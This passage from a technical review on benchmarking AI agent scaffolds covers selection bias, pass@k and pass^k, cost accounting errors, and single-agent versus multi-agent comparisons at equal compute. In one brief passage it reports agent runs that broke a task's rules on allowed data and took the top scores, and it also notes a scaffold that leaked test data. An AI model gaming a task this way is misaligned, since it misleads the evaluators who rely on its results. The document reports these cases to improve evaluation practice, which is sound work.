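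Harness-Bench ran each of seven scaffolds once per model, and on most models the best scaffold scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher than the worst. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median run-to-run variation of 1.5 points on a different benchmark. If Harness-Bench's scores vary by the same amount, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst scaffolds. The gap for one Qwen model was 39 points, far more than that variation would explain.

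Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked for this bias in a preliminary study with six agents and three runs each. On four of six models, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between an agent's best and worst runs. If the agents were equal, this ratio would be about 0.9. On the other two models, the ratio was 1.9 and 3.0 because one agent used little of its computing budget.

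A researcher can correct for the bias by randomly shuffling the scaffold labels within each task, keeping all runs of one scaffold together, and then recalculating the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. This is repeated thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. An even simpler method is to rerun the best and worst scaffolds and report only the new difference, which the selection hasn't inflated.

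### Average success, any success and every success

Repeated trials also allow measures of success other than the average. The average pass rate over all trials is called *pass@1*. The chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds is *pass@k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *pass^k*. If a system succeeds in *c* of *m* trials on a task, the standard estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

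where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

The three measures can rank scaffolds differently. Suppose a ReAct loop has a 70% chance of passing each task, while a planner-executor always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40.

| Measure | ReAct loop | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70.0% | 60.0% |
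| At least one success in three trials | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Success in all three trials | 34.3% | 60.0% |

The ReAct loop scores higher on average and much higher when one success is enough, but the planner-executor is much more consistent. Real systems lie between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five trials, and 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

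A scaffold that answers customers without supervision should be judged mainly on success in every trial, because each failure reaches a customer. Success in at least one trial (pass@k) matters when the user can make several attempts and reliably recognise a good one. Without a reliable check, pass@k overstates what the user will get. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, 10 of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the task's rules on which data the program could use, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the top-scoring program without inspecting it would probably have chosen one that broke the rules.

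## Measuring what each scaffold costs

Two scaffolds with similar pass rates can cost very different amounts to run. Liu and Han found mostly small differences in pass rate between their three scaffolds, but with one model the most expensive scaffold cost four times as much as the cheapest. However, which scaffold looks cheapest depends on what the researcher counts.

### What can be counted

Model providers charge by the token, at a different rate for each kind:

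- *Input tokens* are everything the scaffold sends in a call.
- *Cached input tokens* are the part of the input that repeats the beginning of a recent call exactly. The provider can reuse its earlier work on that text, so it charges less. Some providers also charge extra for storing text in the cache.
- *Output tokens* are what the model writes, including tool requests. They usually cost several times as much as input. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in September 2025.
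- *Reasoning tokens* are the model's internal reasoning. Providers usually bill them as output, even if the user can't read them.

Tokens are only one of several possible measures.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Comparing work across price changes | A cheap cached token counts as much as an expensive output token |
| Model calls | Planning for a provider's rate limits | The length of each call |
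| Tool calls | Load on search engines and other services | How much one call does, since one shell command can replace several file tools |
| Dollars | The bill | Whether a difference comes from the scaffold or from the price list |
| Elapsed time | Users who wait for the result | Server load, which has nothing to do with the scaffold |

These measures often lead to different conclusions. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) ran Codex and DeepSeek's scaffold with the same model on 257 short programming problems. The two scaffolds made similar numbers of model calls per task (6.9 and 6.4), but Codex used 130,000 tokens per task and DeepSeek's scaffold used 54,000. Runta's first test with Kimi K3 compared twelve configurations, and the one with the shortest median time on successful tasks had the third-highest median cost.

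Ranking scaffolds by tokens can also give a different order than ranking them by dollars. Suppose a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Scaffold L sends 2 million input tokens per trial, all cached, and the model writes 20,000 tokens. Scaffold R sends 500,000 input tokens, also all cached, and the model writes 60,000. L therefore uses almost four times as many tokens as R. If cached input costs 28.7% of the full price, as with GLM-5.3-Flash, L costs $0.67 and R costs $0.44. If cached input costs 3.3%, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, L costs $0.17 and R costs $0.32. Liu and Han tested for such a reversal by pricing each of these two models' tokens at the other vendor's rates, and the order of their three scaffolds did not change.

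### Preamble, history and steps

Most of an agent's tokens are input, and three things determine how many there are. Every call sends a *preamble*, which consists of the system prompt and the tool definitions. It also sends the *history* of the trial so far. The number of *steps*, or model calls, determines how often the scaffold sends both. For a preamble of *P* tokens and *k* steps that each add *s* tokens, the formula given earlier for the ReAct loop puts the total input at

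*kP* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2.

Liu and Han measured preambles of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted 12,800 for a later release of Claude Code, using GPT-6 Luna's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). The definitions of its 18 tools made up about two thirds of that. A preamble's length should therefore be reported with the scaffold's version number and the tokenizer used.

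A scaffold with a short preamble can still use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, and it took 141 steps where Claude Code took 104. By the formula, Claude Code sends about 1.73 million tokens of preamble over those steps and mini-SWE-agent about 0.11 million, a saving of 1.61 million. But the history term is 5,356*s* for 104 steps and 9,870*s* for 141, where *s* is the number of tokens each step adds. If *s* is the same in both scaffolds, the longer history outweighs the saving once *s* exceeds about 360 tokens, roughly a page of code. In practice *s* differs too, because Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the history.

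With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code cost more because its input per step was larger. The table gives Liu and Han's mean cost per trial. Where there are two figures, the second is from a rerun. Costs are in yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in dollars.

| Model and tasks | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
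|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hard tasks | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 447 other tasks | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard tasks | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

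Each scaffold is the most expensive with at least one model. The first two rows also suggest that cost is steadier than pass rate, since the scaffolds ranked in the same order by cost, with similar ratios, when they were rerun.

Even at a discount, resending the history can be the largest part of the bill. In Arjmandi's study, deepagents cost $164 more than Anthropic's own scaffold over the recorded trials with Claude Opus 4.8. Of that difference, $124 was for cached input and only $23 was for output.

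Some extra steps come from faults that a developer could fix. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 in five scaffolds at the same reasoning effort. Several scaffolds started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the model hit import errors and kept retrying. Another kind of waste occurred at almost the same rate in all five, which suggests that the model or the tasks caused it. The number of tools a scaffold offered did not consistently predict waste.

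### Cost per solved task

Cost per trial can make a scaffold look economical when it merely fails cheaply. *Cost per solved task* corrects for this by dividing the total spending on all trials, including failures, by the number of tasks solved.

Suppose scaffold A costs $0.40 per trial and solves 50% of tasks, while scaffold B costs $1.00 and solves 60%. On 100 tasks with one trial each, A costs $40 and solves 50, or $0.80 per solved task. B costs $100 and solves 60, or $1.67 per solved task. B spends $60 more to solve 10 more tasks, so each additional solved task costs $6.

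B's $1.67 per solved task is an average that includes 50 successes A would have delivered for less. Someone deciding whether to upgrade from A to B needs the cost of each additional solved task, which is $6. B is the better choice whenever a solved task is worth more than that. If a solved task is worth $5, A yields an average of $2.10 per task after costs and B yields $2.00. If it is worth $20, A yields $9.60 and B yields $11.00. The comparison should also include the cost of failures, such as an engineer's time spent reviewing a bad patch. If each failure costs $4 to clean up, B is better once a solved task is worth more than $2.

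The scaffold with the lowest cost per solved task can therefore be a poor choice. A third scaffold that costs $0.02 per attempt would come out at $0.40 per solved task, half of A's figure, even though it solves only 5% of tasks.

The ratio would be enough if users could buy as many successes as they liked at that price. If every trial of A has an independent 50% chance of success and the user can recognise a failure, retrying until A succeeds costs $0.80 on average. Allowing at most two tries would solve 75% of tasks at an average of $0.60 per task, a higher success rate and a lower cost than B. But if A always solves the same half of the tasks, retries add cost without solving any more. A researcher can use repeated trials to check which case is closer to the truth.

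The cost of each extra solved task is also much less certain than either average. If B's 10-point lead has a confidence interval from 2 to 18 points, the $6 could be anything from $3.33 to $30, even if the costs are known exactly. In Liu and Han's runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode passed 36 at 1.36 yuan. By these figures, the five extra passes cost about 25 yuan each, but a difference of five passes is within the noise, so the extra spending may not have improved the pass rate at all.

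Cost metrics with similar names can be calculated differently. Runta's first report gives a "median cost per successful task", which leaves out failed trials. For Codex, this is $0.12, while the "median cost per task" is $3.47. That gap is hard to explain when Codex passed two thirds of its trials, and neither figure is the cost per solved task. Medians can also miss expensive trials. In Arjmandi's study, the median GPT-5.5 trial used 1.34 million input tokens in OpenAI's scaffold and 1.32 million in deepagents, but deepagents cost $41 more in total.

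### The accuracy-cost frontier

Plotting pass rate against cost shows both measures without combining them into one number. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Systems that no other system dominates form the *accuracy-cost frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier. A and B are both on the frontier, but a scaffold that costs $0.90 and solves 48% of tasks is not, because A costs less and solves more.

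A scaffold on the frontier isn't always worth using. Suppose scaffold C costs $0.70 per task and solves 52%, and no other scaffold dominates it. A user with many tasks could still do better by sending a random half of them to A and the other half to B, which would also cost $0.70 per task but solve 55%. Noise can also put an expensive scaffold on the frontier, since a lead of one task is enough.

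Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a public leaderboard around this kind of plot (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026). Their software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and calculates the cost of each trial. To control for cost, the leaderboard reports it next to accuracy and draws one frontier in dollars and another in tokens. They ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. The dollar figures use prices from 24 September 2025, and users can substitute newer ones.

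In tests of models from 2025, higher spending often did not improve accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. These results may not hold for current models.

The leaderboard is more informative about models than about scaffolds, because most benchmarks had only one scaffold, usually one written for that benchmark. Four had two, but the researchers excluded one of those scaffolds after finding that it leaked test data. They thought a common system was necessary because their survey of earlier work showed that only two of the nine benchmarks had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models they considered.

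### How large the differences are

Some reported differences in token use are very large. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model, on a single task, used 139 times as many tokens in its worst scaffold as in its best. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite a 65-fold difference in input tokens between two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5, and their own experiment found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. They ran Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, once each, and included tokens from failed trials in the count.

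| Scaffold | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 |

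OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so Vats and Golev attribute the gap mainly to the number of tokens per turn. They suggest that faster context growth, the way tools format their output, and differences in token accounting may all contribute.

Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens probably explain much of the gap. Goose's figure with Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per trial, or 750 per turn, compared with 26,000 per turn in OpenCode. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds much the same system prompt, with operating rules and a four-part playbook, and they say Goose also loads a list of the project's files in advance. A scaffold that resends all this with a growing history could hardly average 750 tokens a turn. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out cached or resent input.

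The 40-fold ratio is reliable only if the totals behind it include the same tokens. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is safe because it uses totals, which Goose does report. For the other two scaffolds, however, they added prompt, output and cached tokens, which counts cached tokens twice if the prompt figure already includes them. Every trial went through one gateway, OpenRouter, so its billing records could show whether the totals are comparable. OpenCode and OpenHands, which share an accounting method, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8, and their confidence intervals overlap.

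The study's frontier needs a similar correction because only OpenHands strictly dominates OpenCode. It matched OpenCode's pass rates and used fewer tokens. Vats and Golev say Goose dominates OpenCode too, but Goose passed fewer tasks than OpenCode with each model.

HarnessTax, a study by UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the evaluation company Arena, compared costs in dollars. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, a minimal open-source scaffold. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean account of the study, they drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and ran every combination of model and scaffold three times on each task. They blocked outside network access on the SWE-bench tasks. The team priced all tokens at the direct API rates of 1 September 2026, so subscriptions and discounts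 could not affect the comparison.

On SWE-bench Lite, the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much per trial as the cheapest, depending on the model. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code, and that none of the 42 pass-rate comparisons was statistically significant. With Claude Fable 5, all three scaffolds passed about 97% of trials, but Claude Code cost twice as much as Pi. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) attributes part of the extra cost to the first call, which carried ten times as much context in Claude Code.

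The cost result is stronger than the pass-rate result, because 30 tasks per benchmark are too few to rule out pass-rate differences of several points. Each scaffold also ran at its own "high" effort setting, and PyTorchKR notes that these settings are not equivalent. Some of the extra cost may therefore come from more reasoning, which a user could reduce without changing scaffolds.

Other studies found differences of similar size. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers 22 scaffolds and five models, with four trials on each of 62 tasks. The most expensive scaffold cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest, and each model had a different best-value scaffold. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the research institute imec found that cost per solved coding task ranged from $0.35 to $0.70 across its combinations of scaffold and model. These ratios,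 like Liu and Han's maximum of 4, are far below 40, though they compare money rather than tokens.

Delegation can raise costs further. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurement that, compared with a chat, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many.

### How the accounting goes wrong

Arjmandi's study shows how one line of code can distort a cost comparison. Providers and software libraries define "input tokens" differently. Anthropic's interface leaves cached tokens out of the input count and lists them separately, while OpenAI's and LangChain's counts include them. Arjmandi's software applied the same rule to every scaffold, adding cached tokens to the input count whenever a record had separate fields for them.

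Adding cache reads and writes to the input count was right for Anthropic's scaffold. The rule never applied to OpenAI's scaffold, whose cache field had a different name. But deepagents uses LangChain's input count, which already includes cached tokens, and Arjmandi's software had copied its cache figures into Anthropic-style fields. The rule therefore counted those tokens twice. If a trial used 1,000 input tokens, of which the provider read 900 from the cache and wrote 50 to it, the ledger recorded 1,950. A second error charged for cache writes twice.

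| Model and scaffold | Cost per solved task, original | Cost per solved task, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold | $3.53 | $3.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents | $39.11 | $5.07 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold | $2.88 | $2.88 |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | $22.54 | $3.39 |

The original ledger made deepagents look 11 times as expensive as Anthropic's scaffold and 8 times as expensive as OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.6 and 1.2. The error also triggered an automatic spending limit, which halted the experiment when the ledger reached €3,303. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had billed only about $870 in total.

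Correcting the formula could not account for attempts that ended without a usage record. Anthropic billed $989 for the main experiment, but the recorded usage accounts for only $701. The 58 attempts on that account without a record probably explain most of the $288 difference. Per solved task, deepagents would cost 0.7 times as much as Anthropic's scaffold if the whole $288 belonged to Anthropic's scaffold, and 2.3 times as much if it all belonged to deepagents. Arjmandi therefore can't tell which scaffold was cheaper with Opus. With OpenAI, where only six attempts lacked records, the corrected estimate came within 2% of the bill.

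Cache prices add more uncertainty to cost estimates. Anthropic's software reported a cost of $295 for Anthropic's own scaffold, while Arjmandi calculated $242 from list prices. The list had one price for cache writes, but Anthropic charges more for keeping text for an hour than for five minutes. Cost also depends on the hit rate, which is the share of input the provider serves from the cache. In Runta's first test, the median hit rate was 88% on Codex's successful tasks and 68% on Claude Code's. If a scaffold changes text near the start of the prompt or trims old history, the provider must reprocess everything after the change at full price.

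Other costs don't appear in the main token record. A search service may charge per query, a page-reading tool may call a second model to summarise the page, and a cloud provider charges for the machine that runs the agent's commands. These charges are highest for scaffolds that search or delegate a lot. A scaffold's log may also omit calls made by subagents, or calls that failed after the provider started charging for them. *HarnessMinusMinus* counts every paid call, including failures, and reports the cost of developing the scaffold separately.

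Researchers need to state how they count the cost of retries after technical faults. Arjmandi's 800 planned trials took 891 attempts, and some of the extra attempts were needed because an account had run out of credit. A user would not expect to pay for those retries, but would pay for retries after the scaffold itself crashes. The researcher can report the two costs separately.

Dollar figures also go out of date, since a provider can cut its cache price or replace the model. To let readers recalculate costs, the researcher should publish each trial's token counts for uncached input, cache reads, cache writes and output (with reasoning tokens separate where the provider reports them), along with the numbers of model and tool calls, other fees and the elapsed time. The researcher should include the dated price list with these counts and note whether each input count includes cached tokens.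 Before publishing, the researcher should compare the calculated total with the provider's bill and report any unexplained difference.

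## Comparing delegation with a single agent at equal compute

A team of agents usually uses far more compute than a single agent. If the team also scores higher, the cause may be how it divides the work or just the extra compute. A fair comparison has to give the single agent a similar amount of compute and a sensible way to use it.

In *debate*, a form of delegation, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on true-or-false questions, and five copies of it answer independently. Their majority answer is right 68% of the time before any of them reads another's answer. If the majority answer is still right 68% of the time after the debate, the discussion has not improved accuracy, and the 8-point gain over a single answer comes from the majority vote.

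The natural baseline for a team is *self-consistency*, which means taking the majority answer from several independent samples of one model. It helps less when the samples make the same mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a simple case in which all samples share one outcome with some probability and are otherwise independent. If that probability is 50% in the example above, the majority of five votes is right 64% of the time, and no number of votes raises this above 80%.

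A team also uses more reasoning tokens, because every call produces its own reasoning. A single agent could use those tokens to reason for longer. Comparing a team with one ordinary answer from a single agent therefore mixes the effect of communication with the effects of extra samples and extra reasoning.

### Resources, baselines and the directional rule

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes rules for separating these effects. Researchers record six resources for both systems: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools and verifiers. No comparison can equalise all six, so researchers declare before seeing any results which ones they will match. *PACE* also sorts single-agent baselines into four categories.

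| Category | Single-agent baseline | What a win for the team leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer | Whether extra samples or extra thinking explain it |
| B | Several independent samples, combined without communication | Whether the team used more tokens, time or money |
| C | A baseline with the same budget or cap on a named resource | The effect of every other resource |
| D | A curve of baseline accuracy over a range of budgets | The effect of any resource that is not on the axis |

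A gain can be attributed to delegation only if the team beats a single-agent baseline that used at least as much of every matched resource. A baseline that does as well as the team while using no more of any of these resources is enough to rule out a gain.

| | Team scores higher | Baseline does as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline used at least as much | Gain over that baseline | Undetermined |
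| Baseline used no more | Undetermined | Gain ruled out |

The rule is about average accuracy, so a measured difference still needs a confidence interval. A gain over one baseline also doesn't show that the team would beat the best possible single-agent method at that budget.

A 2025 experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li illustrates the rule. Five agents debated, and the baseline was a majority vote over the answers they gave before the debate. The vote can't have used more compute than the debate, because the debate includes those five answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that, across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. Sampling five answers and taking a vote added almost 8 points to the single-answer score, and the discussion then took away about 3, which left the debate 4.5 points ahead of a single answer.

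### How many samples one debate is worth

Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds. In each round, every agent reads a prompt of *c* tokens and writes an answer of *ℓ* tokens. From round two onwards, it also reads the other *K* − 1 answers from the previous round. The debate therefore uses

*KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens.

One independent sample uses *c* + *ℓ* tokens. Dividing by this gives the number of samples that cost as much as the debate:

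*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* = *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*) is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. A researcher who allows the baseline one sample per agent gives it only a quarter of the debate's tokens. A third round raises the figure to 35 samples, or to 52.5 if every agent rereads all the answers from every earlier round.

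The figure of 20 comes from weighting input and output tokens equally. In the two-round example, the debate makes ten calls, so it generates as much text as ten samples. If output costs five times as much as input and nothing is cached, the debate costs as much as about 13 samples. The fair baseline is therefore 5, 10, about 13 or 20 samples, depending on whether the researcher matches the number of agents, output tokens, dollars or total tokens.

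A majority vote works for short answers like those in GAIA, but no two software patches are likely to be identical. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with several independent attempts plus one further call to select or combine them. If the team has an outside verifier, such as a test suite, the baseline should have it too. On the Moon question, a planner-actor-rater scaffold makes about 12 calls if the rater rejects one answer. Three ReAct trials also make about 12 calls, so a vote over three trials would be a fairer baseline than one trial.

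### What stronger baselines do to published gains

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the framework to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies reported both a single-answer baseline and a sampled one, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline.

The 53 lost leads make up 43% of the apparent wins, but only 15 of them had been larger than noise to begin with. The other 70 wins are not established gains either, because a sampled baseline may still have used fewer tokens than the team.

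Across the eight studies with sampled or resource-matched baselines, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below the baselines. The deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 against resource-matched ones. In the ninth study, which compared systems along a cost curve, teams scored 2 points higher. These averages don't estimate how often delegation helps in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations.

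The same paper includes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 multiple-choice questions. Five agents debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question and scored 56.7%. The baseline curve, built from votes over up to 16 samples, reached 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. Debate scored 1.5 points lower, with an interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so a small gain from debate remains possible. Debate made the agents agree more, and they ended unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

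Agents that all see the same evidence can't give each other new information by talking, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also built a task in which each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates. The evidence they all saw favoured a wrong candidate, while their private evidence favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2%. A vote over 30 samples with the same partial views used almost as many tokens and scored 1.0%.

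A placebo test contradicts the apparent gain from communication. When the researcher replaced each message with one from a different question, the agents scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing. The real messages had mostly kept agents on the wrong candidate, while irrelevant ones led them to abandon it. Without the placebo test, the gain would have been attributed to the messages themselves. A single call given all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. A stronger model might pool the evidence better.

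### Equal caps on thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams under the same cap on thinking tokens. It tests four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions whose answers require chaining several facts. The agents had no tools.

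They tested five team designs, each dividing the cap among its members. In the sequential team, which resembles a planner-executor, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate agent carries out each step, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the parallel-roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work at the same time. In the ensemble, a judge chooses among independent answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the single agent and four of the teams.

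| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads at every cap except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over the best team is 3 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000. The sequential team stays about 4 points behind.

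The teams lead at the 100-token cap partly because the cap was not always enforced. Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential team used 281 thinking tokens and scored 65.4%, while the single agent used 84 and scored 36.8%. This result accounts for about half of the sequential team's average lead at this cap.

At the higher caps, single agents usually stopped long before they reached the limit. On MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000, the DeepSeek model used 724 thinking tokens alone and 2,506 in a debate. It scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% in the debate, so under the directional rule this result counts against debate. The order reversed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in a debate. But the debate also used more thinking tokens (6,615 against 1,522, as reported by Google's interface), so the rule leaves Gemini's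 result undetermined.

At a cap of 1,000, it is unclear even whether the debate or the single agent used more tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did better in a debate, scoring 44.4% against 41.3% for a single agent. Google's interface reported fewer thinking tokens for the debate (661 against 816), which would make the result a gain for debate. However, the debate's visible reasoning was longer, at roughly 760 tokens against 390. By that count the result would be undetermined, because the extra tokens could explain the higher score.

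Tran and Kiela also read the reasoning behind the MuSiQue answers at this cap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed. More often, it drifted from the question. In 23 of its failures, the team found the right answer but left it out of the final response.

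### The information argument and its assumptions

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in context, and *M* the messages that team members pass on. If the messages are produced from *C* alone, the data processing inequality says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. An agent with the full context could write the same messages and then answer from them exactly as the team would. The best possible answer from *C* is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible answer from *M*. On the Moon question, a supervisor who receives only "384,400 km" can't recover the minimum perigee, but an agent with the page can.

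The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models miss things in long or confusing contexts, so a short message may help them more than the full text. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. If a subagent fetches a page that the single agent never reads, the inequality doesn't apply. Even when both assumptions hold, the inequality compares ideal readers of the evidence. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, it doesn't show whether a real model gains more from debating or voting with the same number of tokens.

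Tran and Kiela tested the assumption that an agent uses its context perfectly by damaging Qwen3-30B's reasoning text before it answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. At 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. Masking 70% of the tokens also put the team ahead, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not. Because the damage was artificial, these results show that the order can change, but not how long an ordinary task must be before it does.

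### Equal caps on iterations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on tasks that require tools. They held prompts and tools constant and matched the maximum number of iterations. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

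They tested four team designs. Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents message each other. The table gives average success in percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team design | Best team's lead in points |
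|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1, centralised | +28.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4, decentralised | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7, decentralised | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0, independent | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1, hybrid | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6, hybrid | −22.2 |

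Kim and colleagues report relative changes, so their headline 80.8% gain on Finance Agent corresponds to the 28.2-point gain in the table. The small leads in the middle rows may be partly luck, since each comes from the best of four designs.

The agents' records suggest why finance and crafting differ so much. For a finance question, one agent can examine company filings, another news and a third operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can craft a wall in three turns: it looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

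The single agent and the centralised team did not use equal compute, although Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched maximum iterations and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised team took 27.7. The paper's figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

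The single agent won on PlanCraft despite using less compute, which strengthens that result. On Finance Agent, delegation gained 28 points under an equal iteration cap, but it is unclear whether the gain would hold at equal token use. Taking a vote over three or four single-agent trials, or combining them with a further call, would show how much of the gain depends on dividing the work.

### Single-agent accuracy as a predictor

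Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a team will help. They estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. The rule correctly predicted the effect of a team for 15 of the 16 combinations (94%) of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

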